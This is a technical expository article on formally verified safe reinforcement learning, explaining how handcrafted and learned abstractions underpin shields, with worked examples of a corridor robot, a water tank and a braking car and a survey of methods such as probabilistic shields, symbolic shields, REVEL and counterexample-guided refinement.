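# Handcrafted and learned abstractions in formally verified safe reinforcement learning

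## Formal guarantees, reinforcement learning and abstraction

Reinforcement learning trains software to make decisions by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method produced the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing and health care. But an agent learns what an action does by taking it, and some actions do damage. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that even after training, an agent that always picks the best action it has found may pick a harmful one, and that penalties for unsafe actions do not rule this out.

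Formal verification, a branch of computer science, proves mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the mathematics covers, including cases nobody thought to test. A proof has to be about a mathematical object, so anyone who wants one must first replace the real environment, such as a warehouse or a stretch of airspace, with a simplified model called the *abstraction*. An expert can write the abstraction by hand, or a program can fit it to data. Either way, the proof applies to the abstraction and not directly to the real environment. Such guarantees are "always relative to the world model", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, and they do not protect against hazards that the model leaves out.

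A small example can show many of the ways an abstraction can fail. A robot moves left or right, one position at a time, along a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 8. There is a parcel at 7 and a pit at 8. The robot's position sensor gives the same reading at 6 and 7.

### States, actions and policies

An environment is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P and a reward function R. The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Work on safety adds a labelling function L, which gives the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "in the pit".

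In the corridor, the states are the nine positions. The action "right" leads from s to s + 1 with probability 1, and "left" leads from s to s − 1, except at 0, where the robot stays where it is. A robot in the pit stays in the pit. The robot receives a reward for reaching the parcel at 7.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can choose randomly and can depend on the whole history. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards along a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the ordinary setting, the agent has no access to P and sees only the transitions it makes.

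A high return does not show that an agent is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that must reach a goal on a slippery grid next to lava. Without protection, its reward levelled off at a reasonable value, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Researchers therefore state the safety requirement separately from the reward. They look for the policy with the highest expected return among those that violate the requirement with probability at most p. If p = 0, the agent must never violate it.

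### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Verification researchers use the word "safety" in a narrow sense. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, every infinite run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch, called a *bad prefix*, that no continuation can put right. For the requirement "never enter the pit", the run 5, 6, 7, 8 is a bad prefix because the robot has already fallen in, whatever it does next.

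By contrast, no finite run can violate the requirement that the robot eventually fetch the parcel, because the robot could still fetch it later. Requirements like this are called liveness properties, and most of the methods that follow do not cover them. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. A run violates "fetch the parcel within 30 steps" if it reaches step 30 without the robot having fetched the parcel.

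Safety properties can also depend on the past. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, so that after each switch the setting has to hold for at least three seconds. A closed valve is not unsafe in itself. It is unsafe if the valve opened one second ago. They write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about time in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

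G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

The formula means that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that. A second formula, with open and closed swapped, covers opening.

For every safety property that LTL can express, there is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, that detects exactly the bad prefixes. It reads the labels of the run one by one and enters an alarm state as soon as the run so far becomes a bad prefix. For the valve, its internal state amounts to a counter of the seconds since the last switch. The automaton can be large. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a size that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though safety formulas tend to be short in practice.

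The automaton is useful because its current state records what matters about the history, so a violation can be detected without looking back at earlier states. The *product* model pairs each environment state s with the automaton's current state q and updates both together. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves that the probability of violating the property equals the probability of reaching a pair in the product whose automaton state is the alarm state. "Unsafe" can therefore refer to a set of states to avoid. The corridor example doesn't need an automaton, because the robot's position already shows whether it has fallen.

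### Model checking and shields

Model checking is the automatic, exhaustive analysis of a model against a property. For a finite MDP the basic query concerns the lowest probability with which any policy ends up in an unsafe state. The lava example above uses the query `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]`, where F means "eventually". The answer β(s) for each state s is the smallest solution of a system of equations:

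- β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- otherwise β(s) = the minimum, over actions a, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′), summed over the next states s′.

In the corridor, β is 1 at the pit and 0 everywhere else, because the robot can always get away by choosing "left". An action can be judged by the β of the state it leads to. An exact analysis therefore finds only one bad decision in the corridor, which is "right" at 7, where the next state has β = 1. Even "right" at 6 leads to a state with β = 0.

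Checking one finished policy is of limited use while an agent is still learning, since its policy keeps changing. A *shield* instead checks each proposed action against the abstraction and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, both during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent replaces its choice only when that choice is unsafe. In either case, the proof doesn't depend on the agent's internals, so a shield can guard a neural network that nobody can verify.

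An algorithm computes a shield for absolute safety by solving a game between the agent and its environment, which may pick any outcome the model allows, however improbable. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states. In each round, it adds every state where, whatever action the agent takes, the environment can pick an outcome in the set. When the set stops growing, the states outside it form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to keep the agent inside that region.

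Alechina and Logan solve a small example by hand. It has states 0, 1 and 2, of which only state 2 is unsafe, and the agent can "stay" or "go". In state 1 the opponent can answer either action with a move to state 2, so the agent cannot guarantee safety from state 1, even though that state is not itself unsafe. The only safe choice is therefore to "stay" in state 0. The larger water tank example also has states that are not yet unsafe but from which the agent cannot guarantee safety. The tank holds 100 litres, and opening the valve commits it to three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second, possibly with no outflow. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

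This local check is enough for absolute safety, because if every step ends in the winning region, the whole run stays there. It is not enough when the requirement limits the probability of an accident, as an example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. At each of four steps, an agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The requirement allows a total risk of 0.1. Suppose the shield permits an action whenever the agent could still keep the risk from that point on within 0.1. Then it permits B every time, because the agent could always switch to A afterwards. An agent that takes B four times has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

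Könighofer and colleagues adopt this permissive rule anyway, arguing that stricter rules, which count past risks against the agent even when no harm followed, tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a probability threshold on every policy and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose chance sends the system to one of two states, each with a risky action available, and the threshold allows for the risk in one state but not in both. A policy that takes the risk in only one state is safe, whichever state that is. The shield's decision depends only on the state the system reaches, so it cannot distinguish these safe policies from one that takes the risk in both states. It must therefore either block a safe policy or allow an unsafe one.

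*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem but requires more of the agent. The agent starts with a violation budget, the probability of an accident that the requirement still permits. With every action, it also divides the budget among the possible next states, and the shield allows the action only if the expected budget after the step is no larger than the budget before it. An agent that plans to take its risk in only one of two branches assigns the budget to that branch in advance and none to the other. The shield can then distinguish the policies. The paper proves that, under stated conditions, every policy the shield admits is safe, and that some are as good as any safe policy.

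All of these computations run over the full list of states. Each state takes little time to process, but realistic environments have far too many of them. Könighofer and colleagues mention shields for models with billions of states and still expect real applications to need more states. The remedy is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. A model for keeping a delivery drone clear of buildings must include the wind but can omit the temperature and the address on the package. Goodall and Belardinelli describe the safety abstraction as containing the minimum of the environment's dynamics that the guarantee requires, and as often built from prior knowledge using pessimistic assumptions.

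### The three parts of an abstraction

An abstraction has three parts. The *abstraction map* α maps each real state, or each observation of it, to an abstract state. The *transition model* specifies which abstract states can follow each action, and sometimes their probabilities. The *safety labels* mark abstract states or transitions as safe or unsafe.

For the corridor, let α map positions 6 and 7 to a single abstract state, the cell {6, 7}, and leave positions 0 to 5 and position 8 unchanged. The transition model has to list the possible outcomes of "left" and "right" in each abstract state, including the cell. The labels mark 8 as unsafe and all other states as safe.

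The map limits which states a shield can distinguish. *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a general definition of state abstraction, which goes back to work by Li and colleagues in 2006. Under this definition, decisions in the abstract model treat all real states that map to the same abstract state identically. A shield on the corridor abstraction must therefore either allow "right" at both 6 and 7 or block it at both, however the other two parts are designed.

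An expert can write each part, or a program can learn it, independently of the rest. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take the map and labels as given and estimate only the transition probabilities from data. A robot with a camera might use a neural network trained to map images to abstract states, together with labels written by an engineer. Or an expert might supply a physical model of the motion and have a program learn from recorded accidents which regions are unsafe. Because "handcrafted" and "learned" are coarse categories, anyone making a claim about learned abstractions should specify which parts are learned.

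A fault in the map, the transition model or the labels is enough to void the proof. If the map turns the sensor reading at position 7 into position 5, the shield will let the robot fall even if its dynamics and labels are perfect. The result is the same if the transition model omits the step from the cell to the pit, or if the labels mark the pit as floor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that in practice a shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

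### Soundness and over-approximation

An abstraction is *sound* if anything proved safe on it is also safe in the real system. The standard way to get soundness is *over-approximation*, which means that the abstraction must allow everything the real system can do and may allow more.

Control theorists have an exact form of this condition. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) introduced it as a way of carrying a controller over from an abstraction to the real system, and *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states it for a map between two transition systems. With a condition on the labels added, it comes to this:

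- every action that the abstraction offers at α(s) is available at s;
- whenever action a can take the real system from s to s′, the abstraction has a transition under a from α(s) to α(s′);
- whenever s is unsafe, α(s) carries the label "unsafe".

These conditions suffice because, by the second condition, every run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the real system under the shield has an image α(s₀), α(s₁), α(s₂), … that is a run of the abstraction. The shield keeps all runs of the abstraction away from unsafe labels, so the image contains none. By the third condition, a real run that reached an unsafe state would have an unsafe label in its image, so no real run under the shield reaches an unsafe state.

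In the cell {6, 7}, "right" takes the robot from 6 to 7, which is in the same cell, and from 7 to 8, which is the pit. A sound transition model must therefore list both the cell and the pit as possible results of "right". The opponent in the game can pick the pit, so the shield forbids "right" in this cell. "Left" leads to 5 or back into the cell, and both are safe.

The robot is now safe, but it will never get the parcel. When it arrives at 6 from 5, "right" would be harmless, but the shield blocks it. An abstraction or shield that refuses safe actions is *conservative*. Here the conservatism comes from the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as the abstraction permits. For every action it blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action could lead to a violation. In this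 example, that environment is the same corridor with the robot one step further along.

An over-approximation is more *precise* the less it adds to the real behaviour. Precision is separate from soundness. A model in which every action can lead to every state is sound for any environment with those states, but it is useless because no action in it is safe and no shield exists. The full MDP is perfectly precise but usually too large to analyse. Splitting states can improve an abstraction between these extremes. If 6 and 7 become separate abstract states, and the robot has a better sensor, the shield forbids only "right" at 7. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated the search for such splits, a technique that belongs with abstractions written by experts.

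Some merges lose no precision, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues base their definition of an abstraction on these. Two states may share an abstract state only if they have the same labels and the same available actions, and if each action leads to the same abstract states with the same probabilities (or, where the probabilities are uncertain, with the same set of possible probabilities). Positions 6 and 7 meet the conditions on labels and actions but not the one on transitions. Their transition probabilities differ as much as possible, because "right" keeps the robot in the cell with certainty at 6 and takes it out with certainty at 7.

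Soundness is also an assumption about the world, and it can turn out false in use. So that the shield can be designed for environments that fit the model, the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve counts any run in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the agent. After the first departure, every action is therefore acceptable and the shield's verdicts carry no information. Alechina and Logan call this choice debatable. A cautious engineer would at least want an alarm at that moment, or a fallback such as braking.

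### Why accurate prediction is not soundness

Suppose a program fits the cell's transitions to a log instead of someone writing them by hand. The log holds 100 tries of "right" in the cell. In 95 of them the robot stood at 6 and stayed in the cell, and in the other 5 it stood at 7 and fell into the pit. The log records only abstract states, so it shows 95 steps from the cell to itself and 5 from the cell to the pit, and the program estimates that "right" has a 5% risk of a fall.

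Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula behind this number. A transition model fitted to abstract observations estimates a weighted average of the real transition probabilities, in which each real state s inside the cell has a weight ω(s) equal to its share of the samples. Here that is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

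The 5% is a weighted average of the risks in two states, 0 in one and 1 in the other, so it is not the true risk in either.

| | "Right" at 6 | "Right" at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Real corridor | stays in the cell | falls into the pit |
| Sound abstraction | cell or pit, so forbidden | cell or pit, so forbidden |
| Model fitted to the log | 5% risk | 5% risk |

The fitted model forecasts falls well but is unsafe in a shield that tolerates a 10% risk. It is exactly calibrated on the logged tries, predicting a 5% risk where the robot fell 5 times in 100. The sound abstraction, read as a forecast, gives a false alarm in the other 95. A shield that uses the fitted model lets the robot press "right" twice, because the model puts the combined risk at 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. In the real corridor, a robot that enters the cell at 6 and presses "right" twice falls every time.

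A longer log would not help. The weights 0.95 and 0.05 describe the habits of whoever or whatever produced the log, and with the same habits a million tries would give 5% again, with more decimal places. Nor do the habits stay fixed. An agent that learns where the parcel is will spend more of its time at 7, so the training itself shifts the mixture towards the dangerous state, and the estimate goes out of date just as the robot starts to depend on it. (When a neural network does the merging, the set of states that share one value is called a *fiber*, and the states inside it are much harder to list than 6 and 7.)

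There are results that tolerate some merging error, and it is easy to read too much into them. Starre and colleagues consider merged states whose probabilities of moving to each abstract state differ by at most a small number η, and whose rewards differ by at most η as well. They cite a bound on how much value a policy loses if someone plans it on such an abstraction and runs it in the real MDP:

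(2η + 2γ(n − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of abstract states. This limits lost reward, and it does so only when η is small. For positions 6 and 7 the difference is 1, and the bound then exceeds the largest return there is to lose. Even a small η would leave the safety question open, because a bound on average return does not limit the probability of an accident unless the reward charges for accidents heavily enough.

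### Kinds of guarantee

An *absolute* guarantee means that no run under the shield ever reaches an unsafe state, whatever the environment does within the behavior the abstraction allows. It requires a sound over-approximation but no probabilities, and it is impossible where chance alone can lead to an unsafe state.

A *probabilistic* guarantee limits the probability of a violation to at most some p, often over a fixed number of steps, because even a very rare failure becomes nearly certain over unlimited time. It requires either the true transition probabilities or upper bounds on the risk that can be proved without knowing them.

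A *probabilistic guarantee with a confidence level*, or PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"), applies when the probabilities are estimated from data. It means that, with a confidence of, say, 95% over the samples drawn, the probability of a violation is at most p. Here p limits the probability of an accident on future runs, while the remaining 5% is the chance that the sample was misleading and this limit does not hold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain such a guarantee by planning for the worst transition probabilities inside confidence intervals, and they prove it for abstractions whose merged states behave alike. The cell {6, 7} merges states that behave differently, so the proof does not cover it, however many tries are logged.

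## Abstractions written by experts

Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields to reinforcement learning, ask an expert to provide a finite model of the environment and a safety requirement before training starts. An algorithm then builds the shield from these. Their water tank example is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### From a finite model to a shield

The model of the tank has 100 states, one for each litre of water. Every second it reads the valve setting and the water level and moves to the state for the new level. The expert defines the possible moves from knowledge of the plumbing. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. With the valve closed, the level can therefore only stay the same or drop by a litre. If a reading matches none of the moves, the model goes into an error state,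 which means that the expert was wrong about the tank.

The safety requirement becomes an automaton with six states, because the valve's counter needs three states while the valve is open and three while it is closed. The alarm goes off if the valve switches too early or the level falls below 1 litre or rises above 99 litres.

1. It combines the two automata. Six states times 100 gives 600 pairs. One extra state stands for every violation and another for every departure from the model, so the game has 602 states.
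2. It solves the game by working backwards from the violations. Take a level between 3 and 4 litres, with a valve that has been open for three seconds. If the agent closes the valve, it has to stay closed for three seconds, and in that time the level can fall to between 2 and 3, then to between 1 and 2, then below 1. The water may not fall that fast, but the model allows it, so "close" loses here.
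3. It stores, for each remaining state, the actions that cannot lead out of the winning region. During training the shield only has to look them up.

The finished shield therefore prevents the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres or opening it above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to reward the agent when the shield replaces its proposed action. The agent can receive a penalty, which teaches it to avoid the action, or the reward for the replacement. With the second option, the agent may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because it is rewarded as if it had chosen the replacements. Neither option guarantees that the final policy is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The environment and shield together form another MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge, but only if the agent can see the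 shield's internal state and the shield picks replacements by a fixed rule.

Computing the shields took from under one second to seven seconds. In a maze modelled on Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the board from the first episode. An unshielded simulated car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. These results are good evidence that the algorithm works and that a shield can speed up learning. Getting the model right is harder, and the results are weak evidence that experts can do it, because the researchers knew the rules of their simulated environments. They describe the abstraction for the grid worlds as precise.

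### Probabilistic shields from PRISM models

The tank model lists what can happen and leaves out how likely it is. On a slippery floor this is too strict, since a shield for absolute safety must forbid any step that could end in a slide into lava, however improbable. Experts therefore add probabilities, often in PRISM, the modelling language of a model checker with the same name. A PRISM model consists of guarded commands. If the corridor robot's wheels spin in place one time in ten, the command for moving right is

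`[right] x<8 -> 0.9 : (x'=x+1) + 0.1 : (x'=x);`

The action is available when the condition before the arrow holds. The possible results and their probabilities come after the arrow, and x' is the next value of x.

A model checker uses such a file to compute the lowest achievable accident probability β(s) for every state s. The risk of an action is the average of β over the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The shield permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield permits only the least risky ones.

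*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that carries out this computation before training. The expert supplies the PRISM file, the query, the threshold and a translation function that turns each observation into values of the PRISM variables. This translation function is the abstraction map. MiniGridSafe, a companion collection of grid worlds, generates the PRISM file from the definition of the environment. The two therefore agree by construction, and the expert doesn't have to supply the file or a translation function. This works because the environment is already a program, so a PRISM file can't be generated this way for a physical environment such as a warehouse.

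In the lava world, the agent slips sideways with probability 0.1 on tilted tiles. The experiment averaged five training runs for each of two shield thresholds, 1% and 0.1%. Both shields kept the agent away from the lava, and it earned high rewards early in training with only a few accidents. In a second world, an adversary patrols the grid. It is modeled as always making the worst possible move, rather than moving with set probabilities, and the threshold is 0. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and stayed clear of the adversary, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it. TempestPy has to list every state of the model, which restricts it to small state spaces.

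The threshold δ limits the risk of one action, but small risks add up over a run. In a power-management task, Heck and colleagues required an accident probability of at most 1%. A shield that tolerates a fixed amount of added risk per action blocked nothing, and the accident probability stayed at 47.9%, the same as without a shield. The tolerance is hard to tune. On many of their models, this shield either had no effect or was as strict as a shield for absolute safety.

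Their own shields do keep the total within the limit. One of them starts by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's proposed choices. For each choice, it computes the highest accident probability that any policy could reach using those already permitted plus the new one. If that probability is within the limit, the shield permits the choice. In the power-management task, this shield reduced the accident probability to 1.0% while permitting 79% of the agent's actions. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, it permitted 66% of actions, compared with 21% for a shield that tolerates no risk.

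The permitted set can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. In the earlier example with two risky branches, a shield that updates mid-episode would permit the risk on whichever branch the agent is on, and therefore on both over many episodes.

Heck and colleagues tested models with up to 87,000 states, and their shields answered at least 700 queries a second. However, they assume that the expert knows every transition probability.

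### Proofs about continuous motion

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, which can model the continuous motion of cars and drones without dividing it into a grid. Its models are programs that combine ordinary instructions with differential equations, and the formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of program α. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Nathan Fulton and Platzer (2018) used proofs in this logic to decide which actions a learning agent may take.

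A car is at distance d from a stationary obstacle and approaches it at speed v. Its brakes can decelerate it at a rate of at least B, and its controller can change the acceleration at least once every T seconds. The expert models the motion as d′ = −v and v′ = a, and wants to know which accelerations a ≥ 0 are safe.

The proof rests on the quantity R = 2Bd − v². A car that brakes fully needs a distance of v²/2B to stop, so it can stop in time exactly when R is positive. While the car has acceleration a, R changes at the rate

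R′ = 2Bd′ − 2vv′ = −2v(a + B).

Under full braking a = −B, so R′ = 0 and the car keeps whatever reserve it has. If it accelerates for the whole T seconds instead, it uses up (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv) of the reserve. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the reserve is larger than that:

2Bd > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

At the next decision R is still positive, so the car can still brake in time, and the same argument applies. By induction, the car never hits the obstacle. A statement such as "R > 0" that holds at the start and remains true after every step is called an *inductive invariant*, and most of the methods below search for one.

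With d = 12 metres, v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 and T = 0.1, the left side is 120. For a = 4, the right side is 100 + 9 × 2.04 = 118.36, so the controller may accelerate. For a = 5, the right side is 100 + 10 × 2.05 = 120.5, so the controller may not accelerate. The limit is about a = 4.77.

The proof treats d, v, a, B and T as symbols, so it covers every combination of their values, and a theorem prover can check each step. The abstraction still has the usual three parts: a map that reduces the traffic scene to d and v, differential equations that serve as the transition model, and the label "unsafe" for all states with d ≤ 0. It has infinitely many states, and the shield is one inequality.

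### What the expert can get wrong

| What the expert supplies | Example | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction map | A function that turns observations into PRISM variables | It swaps rows and columns, so the shield checks the wrong square. |
| Possible events | The obstacle stands still | It approaches at 2 m/s. The car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the obstacle covers another 4 metres, so 12 metres are not enough. |
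| Physical constants | Brakes with B = 5 | On a wet road B is 4, and the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. At 12 metres the rule still permits a = 4. |
| Probabilities | A 10% chance of slipping | The real chance is 20%. If an accident takes two slips in a row, its probability is 4% and not 1%. |
| Safety requirement | The tank never overflows and never runs dry | The expert forgets the second half, and the shield lets the agent empty the tank. |
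| Time horizon | No accident within 15 steps | The shield permits a dead end in which the accident comes at step 16. |

The first four mistakes make the abstraction unsound, while the other two result in a correct proof of something the expert did not intend. A sensor error in d can break the braking rule just as a wrong constant can. Run-time monitors can catch some departures from the equations.

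Experts have an advantage here because they often know which way it is safer to err. An engineer unsure about the brakes can write B = 4 where 5 is likely. The car will then keep more distance than it needs, and the proof will also hold on wet roads. The engineer can't make such a choice for a hazard they haven't thought of. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, warn that users who specify the environment or the safety property badly may feel safer than they are.

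### The objection that finite abstractions do not scale

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* that a finite abstraction of a continuous system typically is too coarse to be useful or has too many states to analyse. They add that tools that build such abstractions automatically often need hours for simple four-dimensional systems.

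Suppose an expert models a braking car by dividing distance into bands of 10 metres, tracking speed exactly and letting the controller act every 0.1 seconds. At 10 metres per second the car covers 1 metre per step, so from 20.5 metres it can cross into the next band in a single step. A sound model has to allow this crossing from anywhere in the band, because it doesn't record the car's position within the band. The opponent in the safety game can then move the car one band closer at every step. Full braking takes 2 seconds, or 20 steps, so the model can rule out a crash only from about 200 metres away, although the real car stops in 10 metres.

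Bands of 10 centimetres reduce this surplus to about 2 metres but require a hundred times as many bands. The other variables need fine bands too. With 100 bands per variable, four variables give 100 million states and sixteen give 10³².

The objection holds for grids but not for every abstraction that an expert can write, since the braking rule handles the same car without a grid. But somebody had to find the quantity R, and few people could find such a quantity for a system with sixteen variables. Much of the later work is on automating that step.

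### Symbolic shields

Zhu and colleagues start from a neural network that has already learned to control the system. Their algorithm looks for a much simpler program that behaves similarly and can be proved safe. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program is a single line, which sets the control action to −12.05η − 5.87ω. The algorithm then looks for a polynomial E over the state variables that meets three conditions:

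- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state;
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every initial state;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the simple program takes the system from s to s′.

Together these imply that the simple program never leaves the region E ≤ 0 and so never reaches an unsafe state. This region is the invariant, as R > 0 was for the car. At run time the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the region, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the simple program chooses the action for that step.

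If no polynomial covers all initial states, the algorithm verifies the program for a smaller set, then picks an initial state that is still uncovered and finds another program for it. The final program switches between these programs. One version of the pendulum needed three of them.

The method can handle far more variables than a grid can. On a desktop computer, building a shield took about 20 minutes for a platoon of eight cars with 16 variables and about 10 minutes for an oscillator with 18 variables. Eight of the 15 neural controllers tested violated the safety property at least once in 1,000 simulated runs, and the shields prevented all of these violations. The shields rarely had to intervene. For example, on a pendulum with tightened limits, the shield overrode 414 of 5 million decisions.

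This method is less precise than solving a finite game, which finds the largest safe region that the model allows. It finds only one region around one simple program. A state outside that region may be safe, but the shield still intervenes because no proof covers it. On the oscillator, the shield intervened 93,703 times, and about a quarter of those interventions were unnecessary. The user also has to choose the degree of the polynomial. For the pendulum, the search found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight-car platoon, degree 8 was too high.

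Two details weaken the link to the physical system. First, the proof is about a version of the equations in which time advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and the rate of change is constant within each step. For an accelerating car, this omits the term ½aT². With a = 4 and the earlier T of 0.1 seconds, the omission is only 2 centimetres per step, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. The proof of the braking rule avoids this problem because it covers the motion between decisions. Second, Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances such as a curve in the road, with bounds that come from fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no largest value, so any bound excludes some disturbances, and the guarantee is not absolute unless the expert has other grounds for the bound.

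The shield in this method appears only after training, so it cannot protect the system while the network is learning. Anderson and colleagues close that gap with a system called REVEL. Its policy has a neural part f, a simple verified part g and an invariant φ that proves g safe:

if every state that f(s) could lead to lies in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

Training changes only f, and this cannot make the agent unsafe because the test and the fallback stay the same. Periodically, REVEL fits a new fallback g to the improved policy, proves it safe and computes a new φ. The new shield lets the agent enter regions that the first shield would have blocked. In a cruise-control task, a car with a fixed shield slowed down early, while the car trained with REVEL closed the gap to the car ahead faster and braked later without hitting it.

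REVEL reached lower costs than a fixed shield on four of ten tasks, two of them by a wide margin. Two standard learning methods without verified shields each broke the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks. One of them, constrained policy optimization, averaged 9,906 violations per run on the pendulum task, although it was designed for safe learning.

REVEL still takes the hours that Zhu and colleagues complained of, but as computing time. On eight of the ten tasks, shield updates took an average of 87% of the training time, and on an obstacle-avoidance task they took almost eight hours. REVEL also still needs expert work. Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model for each task by hand, replacing functions such as the sine with straight-line upper and lower bounds, and they had to supply the first shield. The model stays fixed throughout training, which they name as a limitation.

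### Refinement by counterexample

Another answer to the objection is to keep the grid but make it fine only where necessary. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, begins with large boxes. One example is a car in a valley, whose state is its position and velocity. A box might hold every state with a position from −1.0 to −0.8 and a velocity from −0.5 to −0.3.

Unusually, the neural network receives the box as its input instead of the exact state. It therefore outputs the same action everywhere in a box, and a model checker can analyse the trained controller as a finite system. If the check fails, the model checker returns the boxes where the property is violated. Trainify splits these into smaller boxes, trains the network further on the new grid and checks again. In the corridor, the same procedure would split only the cell {6, 7}.

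The final check can cover more than safety because it runs on the finished controller. Jin and colleagues write their requirements in a logic that can also express goals, such as the car eventually reaching the hilltop. On six standard control tasks, their controllers were easier to verify than conventionally trained ones and collected similar or higher rewards.

Refinement only fixes abstractions that are too coarse. Trainify takes the equations of motion as given and assumes that each action has exactly one result. If the expert has the wrong mass for the car, the model checker's counterexamples use the same wrong mass, so further splitting will not reveal the error. Refinement also only postpones the growth in the number of states. Halving a box along every axis produces 4 boxes for two variables and 65,536 for sixteen, so the method depends on needing few splits.

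### Constants that the expert does not know

An expert may know the equations but not the value of every parameter in them. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the expert leave those parameters unspecified. The proof covers all their possible values, and the system uses statistical inference to narrow the range at run time. The shield becomes more permissive as the range narrows.

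The braking rule shows why this can work. The proof holds for every positive B, and a car with better brakes than assumed only stops sooner, so the controller can use any reliable lower bound on B. With 12 metres left to stop and a speed of 10 metres per second, a bound of 4.9 permits a = 3 but not a = 4. Once enough braking manoeuvres have raised the bound to 5, the rule also permits a = 4.

This partly corrects the wet-road mistake in the table, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic because a bound based on measurements has some probability of being wrong. The measurements also have to describe the road the car is on now. For example, twenty stops on dry asphalt provide little information about how the car will brake when it first reaches ice.

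A change is easier to handle when the expert knows about it. When Zhu and colleagues made their pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, the old network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Once the equations included the new mass, their algorithm took about ten minutes to produce a shield that prevented the failures, and they did not have to retrain the network.

### Help with writing and checking the model

A finished shield is usually a table with thousands of rows, so an expert cannot easily find mistakes in it. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) compute small decision trees that explain the shield's decisions. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. One tree shows that the state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second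 shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. A third shows that keeping speed would move the vehicle to position 5, from which even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

An operator can use this to understand the shield, and an engineer to correct the model. Anyone who knows that the real vehicle stops within a metre from that speed will see that the model's brakes are too weak. The trees are less useful for finding the opposite mistake, because if the model's brakes are too strong, the shield blocks too little and there is no blocked action to ask about.

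When the algorithm finds that no shield exists, the expert can use the safety game to find out why. If the agent has no winning strategy, the environment has one, and the expert can read it. Suppose the water tank holds only 6 litres. If the agent opens the valve, the environment lets nothing flow out, and three seconds of inflow can make the tank overflow. If the agent keeps the valve closed, the environment drains a litre per second until the tank is dry. The expert can then see the need to change the size of the tank, the rate of inflow or the rule that the valve must hold its setting for three seconds.

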